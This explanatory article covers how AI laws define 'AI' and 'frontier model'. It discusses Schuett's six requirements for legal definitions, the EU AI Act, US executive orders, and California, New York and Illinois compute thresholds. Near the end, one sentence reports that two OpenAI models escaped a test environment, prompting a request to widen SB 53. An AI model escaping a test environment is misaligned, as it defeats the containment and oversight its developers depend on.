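# How AI laws define "AI" and "frontier model"

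## What a legal definition must do, and why "AI" does badly

An AI law is a binding rule about how people build, sell or use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and several US states have passed narrower statutes. In each case, the drafters first had to decide which systems, models or companies the law covers. Only developers covered by the law take on duties under it, so the wording of the definitions can matter more than the obligations. Some drafters define "AI" in general terms, while others name particular techniques or uses. The most recent laws single out "frontier models", loosely the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually by the amount of computation used to train them.

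John McCarthy and other computer scientists first used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and researchers have never agreed on what it means. It now covers programs that play games, write text, fake videos, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) argues that legislators should not base a law on so broad a term. Schuett first posted the paper in September 2019 as "A legal definition of AI", had revised it by August 2021 to cover the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and published it in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2023.

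### Scope, terms and definitions

A law's scope determines which cases it applies to and has four parts: material (what the law regulates), personal (whom it regulates), territorial (where it applies) and temporal (when it applies). The Commission's 2021 proposal covered the first three in one sentence, under which the regulation would apply to providers who place AI systems on the market in the Union, wherever those providers are based. "AI systems" sets the material scope, "providers" the personal scope and "in the Union" the territorial scope. The start dates, which set the temporal scope, were elsewhere in the text.

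Schuett deals only with material scope. He leaves out territorial and temporal scope because they depend on the details of each jurisdiction, and personal scope because he thinks it is difficult enough to need its own paper. His analysis therefore doesn't address frontier AI proposals that apply to companies based on their size or spending rather than to individual models.

Within the material scope, Schuett distinguishes the term that sets the scope, as in "this law applies to AI", from the definition of that term, as in "AI means the following". A legislature can change either without changing the other.

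The US government recently changed its name for AI without changing the legal definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition of the new term, which is the one section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already gave for "artificial intelligence". It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump's earlier order on AI policy, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition.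 A weather-forecasting program that counted as AI before the 2026 order therefore counts as Super Intelligence after it, and nobody's legal duties towards the program have changed.

The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, also reads the order as leaving the wording and scope of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged until Congress or an agency amends them. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name*, warns companies that they will see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies keep using "AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Federal usage is mixed too. Giella found that half of the twelve Energy Department projects in an announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their names.

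The opposite case, one term with two meanings, is more dangerous for a drafter. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Six days before the executive order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a bill in Congress that would ban one particular type of AI, superintelligence. If the bill were read using the order's definition, it would ban weather forecasting software.

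Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November 2026. If Congress enacted a new definition, federal law could cover more or fewer systems.

### Six requirements and where they come from

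Legislators must follow constitutions, treaties and general legal principles, and a court may strike down a statute that violates them. Schuett derives four of his six requirements for a legal definition from such principles and the other two from good legislative practice. To his knowledge, nobody had compiled such a list before. Scholars had used most of the requirements individually, rarely identifying their legal basis.

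A park by-law makes a convenient small example. Suppose a town council bans "vehicles" from a park to protect people on foot.

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, as when the ban on vehicles also keeps out prams. The legal objection to over-inclusion rests on the principle of proportionality, which Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union states as a rule that the Union may go no further than its objectives require. The objection has a weaker legal basis in the United States, where courts apply proportionality in several areas of constitutional law but not as a general principle.

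A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law should have covered. For example, a by-law that bans vehicles but defines them as having four wheels doesn't ban motorcycles. Schuett bases the requirement to avoid under-inclusion on effectiveness, the degree to which a regulation achieves its aims. He adds that legal scholars dispute this concept. It seems to be the weakest of the four legal foundations.

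A definition is precise if one can tell whether a case falls under it. "Vehicles over 50 kilograms" is precise, while "large vehicles" is not. A definition is understandable if people without expert training can, at least in principle, apply it, which rules out a by-law written as a formula for kinetic energy. In the EU, both requirements follow from the principle of legal certainty. The Court of Justice has held that individuals must be able to know their rights and obligations unequivocally. American courts reach a similar result through the vagueness doctrine, which rests on due process. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is unconstitutional if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

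Good legislative practice requires a legal definition to be practicable and flexible. A practicable definition lets officials decide a case with little effort, from information they normally have, which keeps the courts efficient. A ban on vehicles "whose riders intend to go fast" would be impracticable, because a park keeper cannot check intentions. A flexible definition still works when technology changes, so the legislature does not have to update it constantly. A ban on "petrol-driven vehicles" would be inflexible, because it would not cover electric scooters.

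The by-law also shows why definitions so often cover the wrong things. The council wants to prevent injuries, but nobody at the gate can measure the injuries a given machine will cause. The council therefore uses a proxy, which is something measurable, such as weight or the number of wheels, that stands in for those injuries. Every proxy is imperfect and can be over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both. In AI law the best-known proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which stands in for dangerous capability. The word "AI" is also a proxy, and a much cruder one, when a legislature worried about certain harms regulates everything called AI.

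### The argument against "AI" as a scope term

Schuett's case runs in four steps.

1. Legislators should use the term "AI" to set a law's material scope only if they can define it in a way that suits regulation.
2. A suitable definition meets the six requirements, above all those that come from higher-ranking law.
3. Existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements.
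4. So legislators should not use the term to set the material scope.

Most of the analysis is in the third step, where Schuett collects twelve definitions (five from computer scientists and philosophers, three from legal scholars and four from policy documents) and judges them together.

| Do existing definitions meet the requirement? | Schuett's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | They cover harmless systems, such as game-playing programs |
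| Not under-inclusive | No | Some leave out systems that fail at their goals or do not use language |
| Precise | No | They rest on "intelligence" or "goal", which are as hard to define as AI |
| Understandable | Debatable | The words are familiar, but popular culture gives people a misleading picture |
| Practicable | Debatable | A court may be able to check whether a system reaches its goals, but it cannot run a Turing test in every case |
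| Flexible | Yes | Some definitions are decades old and still cover new systems |

(In a Turing test, a machine passes if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.)

Schuett calls this scoring "necessarily subjective". He also concedes that a yes-or-no answer gives a false impression, since a definition can be more or less precise, but he defends the simplification because courts must ultimately decide yes or no. The table is one lawyer's reasoned judgement, and another lawyer could reach a different verdict on one or two criteria. But to show that "AI" works as a legal term, a critic would have to overturn the verdict that it is over-inclusive. That verdict is the best supported of the six, because almost any definition broad enough to deserve the name "AI" covers a chess program.

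The third step covers only existing definitions, and someone might write a better one. Schuett therefore goes further and doubts that any definition, however well drafted, could meet all the requirements. He argues that the term "AI" is so broad that it will always cover systems with very different risks, which the law ought to treat differently.

Schuett's own definition of over-inclusiveness limits his claim, because wording can be too broad only in relation to a law's purpose. Congress loses little by counting chess programs as AI in a law that funds AI research, but the same wording would be absurd in a law that requires developers to obtain a licence before release. Schuett's argument is about regulatory laws written to reduce specific risks, and it is much weaker against statutes that organise research or public reporting.

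### Two definitions put to the test

In 2016, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed defining AI as machines able to perform tasks which, in a human, "would be said to require intelligence". Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had given nearly the same definition in the 1960s, and the British government's Office for AI used a similar one in 2019.

Scherer's definition is over-inclusive. A person needs intelligence to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, so a pocket calculator counts as AI. The definition can also be under-inclusive. Schuett uses Scherer's own example of a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. If a system must succeed at its task to count as AI, the car's maker can argue that the law doesn't cover it, even though this failure makes the car dangerous. The definition is also imprecise, because it depends on what human intelligence is, which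 psychologists and philosophers still dispute, and it doesn't specify whose opinion decides what "would be said" to require intelligence.

The formula does better on the remaining requirements. Anyone can read it, though a court would have to decide what a task demands of a human mind. It is also flexible. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", and a law that followed everyday usage would cover less as that happened. Scherer's wording resists this because it depends on whether a task takes intelligence when a person does it, as chess still does. But for the same reason, it also covers calculators.

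Section 238(g) of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 takes a different route. Congress wrote it for a programme of AI research in the Defense Department, and a White House document of 2020 reused it. It offers five descriptions of AI:

- a system that works in changing and unpredictable conditions with little human oversight, or that learns from data and improves
- a system that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
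- a system designed to think or act like a human, neural networks included
- a set of techniques, machine learning included, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals

The list owes a good deal, as Schuett notes, to the opening pages of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook.

If a system has to fit only one description, the definition is very wide. A thermostat arguably fits the first item, and a spam filter certainly fits the second half of that item. The definition also covers the bad driverless car, because the car learns from data whether or not it drives well. Schuett writes that "some" definitions are under-inclusive, and section 238(g) could fairly be considered an exception.

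The parts differ in precision. "Neural networks" and "machine learning" are terms an engineer can apply with confidence, but they also cover the small network that reads postcodes on envelopes. "Human-like" and "rationally" are as vague as anything in Scherer. Schuett examines the problem with rationality. A rational system is supposed to choose the action with the best expected result, but in a complicated environment nobody can establish beforehand which action that is, and no system finds it every time. A judge would have to decide how often a system must find it to count as rational.

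Practicability is mixed for a similar reason. A developer knows whether a product contains a neural network, but how much human oversight it gets depends on the customer. The definition is again strongest on flexibility, since its wording easily covers chatbots that appeared years after Congress passed it.

The definition now used for "Super Intelligence" is no better. It matches, word for word, one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2019. Schuett includes the OECD text among the twelve definitions he examines and finds this kind of wording highly over-inclusive, because many harmless systems produce outputs that influence their surroundings.

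### Can the courts sort it out?

Scherer points out that imprecision is normal in law. Statutes often use words like "reasonable", and courts have managed to apply them. Schuett answers that some terms are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. He offers no measure of this, but the examples of the thermostat and the pocket calculator make it plausible. He also argues that a vague statute would leave judges to build up a definition case by case, and that their definition would have to meet the same requirements.

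Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, and separately Jacob Turner, have suggested that courts could define AI more precisely than a legislature can. Schuett does not contest this. He attributes the disagreement to legal tradition, because lawyers from civil law countries, like him, prefer definitions in statutes, while common law scholars are used to definitions that courts work out.

That concession partly weakens his answer to Scherer in the United States and Britain. If courts are better at defining the term, leaving it to them improves the definition as well as changing who writes it. The objection from legal certainty still holds. A court defines a term only after someone has brought a case, and until then every developer near the boundary has to guess whether the law applies. That may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but when a law requires safety work before a system's release, the developer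 needs the answer before any court has had a reason to give one.

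## Defining AI by technology and by risk

Schuett's alternative is a risk-based definition. A legislature first decides which risks it wants to reduce, then writes a definition that covers their main causes. A technology-based definition identifies systems by what they are or how engineers build them, regardless of how people later use them. The two can overlap, because a technique may itself be a main cause of a risk. Schuett quotes the lawyer Jacob Turner, who wanted lawmakers to ask "why do we need to define AI at all?" before asking what AI is.

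### How a system is made, what it is for and what it can do

Schuett sorts the causes of risk into technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). For each, he gives definitions that a legislature could copy.

One technical approach is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The model definition is "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and the value function estimates future reward. A system trained this way may damage things that its reward leaves out, exploit a loophole in the reward, or be hard for operators to interrupt safely.

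For applications, Schuett uses a definition of facial recognition from the EU's former data protection working party. The definition covers the automatic processing of digital images of faces to identify, verify or categorise the people in them. The risks are racial and gender bias and loss of privacy, especially when police use the technology.

The capabilities Schuett lists include automated decision-making, "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement". This excludes software that only makes suggestions to a person. A legislature could narrow it further to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Schuett contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of birthdays with one that can buy things.

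He then scores the three categories against the same six requirements that he applied to "AI".

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

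All three categories improve on "AI" almost entirely in clarity. They meet the criteria of precision, understandability and practicability, whereas "AI" did not clearly meet any of them. A developer knows whether a product uses reinforcement learning, and a police force knows whether it is using facial recognition. But technical approaches and capabilities cover the wrong systems just as "AI" does. Schuett points out that a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects, but their risks are very different.

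The only pass on over-inclusiveness, which Schuett gives to definitions by application, is also doubtful. Schuett judges these definitions under-inclusive because systems put to the same use do not all pose the same risks, but that is a reason to think they cover too much. A better reason to judge them under-inclusive is that a list of uses misses any use nobody thought to list.

On flexibility, he rates technical approaches "unknown" because nobody can say whether today's techniques will last, and applications "debatable" because new uses will almost certainly appear. Some evidence now supports his judgment that capabilities meet this criterion. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted lawmakers to modify existing definitions of AI to cover systems that generate text and images. The Algorithmic Accountability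 Act, a 2019 US bill, instead used the term "automated decision system", set its scope by the effect on decisions, and needed no update.

### Combining the elements

Schuett recommends combining several categories because no single one fits the risk. His example is a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labeled with the right answer.

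The regulation would cover a network that police use to search camera footage for wanted people, if its supplier trained it on photographs labelled with each person's name. It wouldn't cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner, or the police station's spam filter, so the combination removes much of the over-inclusion.

Suppose the supplier then switches to a network that learned about faces by filling in missing parts of unlabelled photographs. The police use it in the same way, and it can lead them to arrest the wrong person just as easily. But Schuett's definition of supervised learning requires "labeled input-output pairs", so the supplier has a good argument that the regulation no longer applies.

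This will happen with any combination of this kind, because each condition joined by "and" can exclude systems but can't add any. Extra conditions can therefore reduce over-inclusion, but they can't reduce under-inclusion and may make it worse. All three categories are already under-inclusive. Schuett claims only that combining them reduces over-inclusion and increases precision. A legislature that also wanted full coverage would need many such clauses as alternatives, and would have to keep adding more.

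### The AI Act before and after

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was close to this design. It defined an AI system as software that developers build with a technique listed in Annex I and that can produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Annex I had three groups of techniques:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems
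- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Annex III listed high-risk uses. Schuett called the term "AI" in this proposal an "empty shell", presumably included for communications purposes, because the two annexes determined the proposal's scope. He thought the design reasonable but too coarse. Any technique in Annex I was enough to meet the definition, so a recruiting tool built on simple statistics would be treated the same as one built on supervised learning, although their risks differ.

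Other critics thought the definition far too broad. The computer scientist Patrick Glauner (2022) objected in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that any program that computes an average uses a statistical method and would therefore be AI. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz, 2021) warned of significant costs from regulating such a wide range of software. *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (Grady, 2023) asked the EU to limit the definition to specific approaches that create significant challenges. A contributor to Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* worried instead that an over-specified definition would give providers loopholes.

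The legislature removed the list of techniques. Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system whose design gives it more or less autonomy and which may adapt once it is in use. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Examples of these outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which can affect a physical or virtual environment.

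This is nearly the same as the OECD's revised definition, except that the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, gives international convergence as one reason for following the work of international organisations. The OECD's 2019 wording, which US law still uses, has neither "content" nor "infers" and requires humans to set the objectives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had objected to the same requirement in the EU proposal. Its *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* argued that a self-driving car might escape the law whenever its software set its own objectives, such as avoiding a collision. The Act closes that gap by including "explicit or implicit objectives".

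### What "autonomy" and "infers" do

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) go through the new wording element by element. The Commission approved a draft of them on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

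The autonomy requirement excludes little beyond machines that people operate entirely by hand, because a system needs only "some degree of independence" from human involvement. A program that takes typed input and works out an answer by itself has enough autonomy, and on that reading so does a pocket calculator. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because under the Act a system "may" have it but doesn't need to.

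The European Commission treats the remaining term, "infers", as indispensable. In a narrow sense, to infer is to derive an output from an input, which every program does. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, as also requiring developers to build the system with techniques that let it learn from data or draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. This excludes the calculator, since people wrote all its rules.

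The list of techniques has partly returned in Recital 12. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which are the first two groups of the old Annex I, but omits the statistical group. The wording of Article 3(1) can now stay the same when techniques change, but a developer has to consult a preamble and a non-binding document to find out what it means.

The Commission gives four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition even where, in some cases, they use machine learning:

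- systems that speed up established optimisation methods, such as a learned component that approximates cloud physics inside a weather model
- basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

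The Commission excludes the chess program, which many definitions of AI cover for no good reason, but the boundaries it draws are unclear. It lists sorting and searching among the operations by which knowledge-based AI can "reason", and then excludes databases that sort and filter. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI and later refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems". It also suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing, although a method's age is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

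The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, complained that the guidelines "ask more questions than they answer", but doubted that this matters much in practice. The Act's main duties apply to narrow categories of use, and the technology in those categories will often clearly be AI. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Schuett's "empty shell" is therefore still a fair description, except that a system in a high-risk use is not subject to the high-risk duties if it does not count as AI.

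### Simple systems with serious effects

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, had warned about this before the Act was final. In March 2022, when some wanted to restrict the definition to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, she published "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI" in *Wired*. According to her university's summary, the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she objected that this could lead to a lack of oversight. She also worried that a badly drawn definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system". She preferred a simple, broad definition.

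Bryson returned to the argument in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). She writes that someone refused a loan should get enough explanation to check that the lender respected their rights, even if the lender's system was "put together using clockwork and hamsters". She does not think this is unfair to the makers of simple systems, because they can easily defend their systems in court.

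Many lenders use logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of facts about the applicant into a probability of default. The Commission's guidelines mention it among the well-established methods in their exclusion for optimisation, so a lender could argue that its scoring model is not AI. A regulator could reply that the exclusion is about making computations faster, and that this model learned its weights from data to judge people. The text supports both readings, though the lender's choice of method makes no difference to the applicant.

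Bryson has the stronger argument where a law limits its duties to a list of uses. Under such a law, Glauner's averaging program counts as AI but carries no high-risk duties unless someone uses it for a listed purpose, and then there is reason to examine it. The complaint about breadth is much stronger against duties that apply to every AI system. For example, Article 4 of the Act required all providers and users of AI systems in business to ensure that their staff understood AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened this to a duty to support such learning, partly because of the burden on small companies.

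The same amendment shows that definitions by use can also cover too much. The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because they are "safety components" of products, and the legislature found that its definition of that phrase risked making the high-risk category too broad. It now wants the phrase to cover systems that their provider intends for preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property. Features that serve only convenience or performance no longer count. This is hard to reconcile with Schuett's judgement that definitions based on applications are not over-inclusive.

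### Regulating the conduct instead

If the technique matters so little, a legislature could prohibit the harmful conduct without mentioning AI. Schuett quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who see no need to decide whether a car is a robot and want "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior". Glauner argues that new bans should not mention AI because people may find other ways to do the same thing. This position is strong for products with one purpose. For example, a rule against discrimination in lending applies whether a regression model, a neural network or a bank manager makes the decision, so courts don't have to define intelligence.

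Regulating conduct works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes how criminals might use one to write text or code for phishing and ransomware attacks. The law can punish the criminal, but the developer has not committed the crime. Adams and colleagues compare the move to general-purpose models to the step from a calculator to a general-purpose computer. Developers find it harder to foresee how others will use their systems, and more people influence what the systems do. A rule about conduct mostly takes effect after the harm, against a user whom the police may never find. It puts no duty on the one company that could add safeguards for all users at once. A list of high-risk uses has a similar weakness, and the AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

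For some harms there is a middle way. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law without intending this use. The rule is workable because a regulator can recognise the harm in the output, which is much harder when nobody can list the dangerous outputs in advance.

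### Schuett on general AI

Schuett briefly considers the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He thinks a risk-based definition could still work, but with more weight on capabilities.

The risk from AGI would depend heavily on the technical approach, since methods for making it safe would depend on how its developers built it. But researchers disagreed about whether the techniques of the time could produce AGI, so he advises against relying on technical approaches alone. Applications help less, because an AGI would have no particular application. At most, he suggests distinguishing broad types, such as systems that only answer questions and systems that carry out commands.

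The capability that defines AGI is generality. Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI could meet his requirements, mainly because he expects it to be too vague. Capabilities met the precision requirement in his table, where the example was whether a machine can move physical objects, but there is no similar yes-or-no test for how general an intelligence is.

He proposes defining capabilities that could lead to AGI instead, and gives one example, "recursive self-improvement", which would mean "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The aim is sensible, but the wording is too loose for a statute. It would cover a harmless chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself, but might exclude a model that writes the training code for its successor, because the successor's performance improves rather than its own.

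## Defining frontier models by training compute

No simple test shows how general or how dangerous a model is, so legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used in training, which developers can calculate. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is the number of these operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Chip makers instead advertise operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to the car's speed.

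### Estimating the number

For a language model, engineers multiply three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

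Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but less than half of the 10^26 threshold in American laws.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of these chips would need ten weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, while a cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long.

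### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made a detailed early case for compute thresholds. Their argument relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's prediction error. More compute reduces error, which usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails in a job people rely on it to do. They concede that each of these connections is imperfect and that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk".

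Training compute has practical advantages over more accurate proxies. Developers can estimate it before training, because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned in advance. Tests for dangerous capabilities require a trained model, so they come too late to trigger a rule that protects the model from theft during training. Outsiders can check the compute figure against a cloud provider's records without seeing the model or its data. A developer could also escape a benchmark-based rule by training a model to score badly on that benchmark, but using less compute without improving the training methods produces a weaker model.

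By Schuett's criteria, a compute threshold is precise and practicable. It seems to do poorly on understandability because it is written in technical terms, but this matters less when the only people who must apply it employ engineers who have already calculated their models' training compute.

The last advantage is that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, under what they call an optimistic assumption about chip rental. This advantage applies more to the American threshold than the European one, since plenty of start-ups can raise $7 million. It also shrinks over time, because the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite.

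Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute only as a first filter. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which more burdensome safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. EU law already treats large websites similarly, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to ignore compute altogether, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright just as a large one can.

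### The clauses

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. Its reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it described by their dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the duties would cover any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences (quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

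California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill's final text defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model (one trained further, usually on narrower data) counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

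The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may rebut the presumption by arguing in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

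California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for many different tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly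 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's review of the bill (2025).

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act drops the cost threshold and the distillation rule, and adopts California's revenue tier. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

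Illinois copied the same definitions into a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The laws differ mostly in the duties they impose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, and that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Second condition | Status in December 2026 |
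|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the result | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
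| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

SB 53 may still change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, the company asked California on 21 August 2026 to extend the law's duties to models still in training or evaluation. The request would have changed when the duties begin but not the 10^26 threshold. The legislature's session ended ten days later, and there is no sign that it amended the definition.

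### The same model under different laws

The form of a threshold can matter more than its size. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 million trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The run would have cost $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, but suppose falling prices have since halved that to $70 million.

The executive order's fixed threshold would have covered the model, and the company could not have contested this. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because the training run cost less than $100 million. In the EU, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the company either accepts the duties or tries to persuade the Commission that they should not apply. In California, the model is a frontier model, but its developer has only the lighter duties.

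If Google trained an identical model at the same price, the result would change in only one of the four. Google's revenue would subject it to California's heavier duties, but SB 1047 would still have exempted the model because its cost condition depended on the price of the training run, not on who paid for it. Revenue is an odd measure of resources, since a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is not a "large frontier developer".

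Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below every general American threshold, regardless of Meta's revenue, but above the European threshold for presuming systemic risk. The executive order would have covered a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations. The laws now in force cover only general-purpose or foundation models, so they probably exclude a model that works only on biological sequences.

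The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations, or on enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The final text dropped the performance test and required models to meet both the 10^26 threshold and the cost condition. *Legal Considerations* explains that the May version guarded against missing capable models that need little compute, while the final version guarded against covering cheap models. Only the May text would cover a model that matched a 2024 frontier model with 2 × 10^25 operations because of better methods.

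*Legal Considerations* also judged that the cost condition made no difference in the short term, because a training run of 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. Under Heim and Koessler's lower cost estimate, the condition would have exempted models just above 10^26 from the start. Adding a dollar threshold to a compute threshold therefore also adds uncertainty about training costs.

### What counts as training

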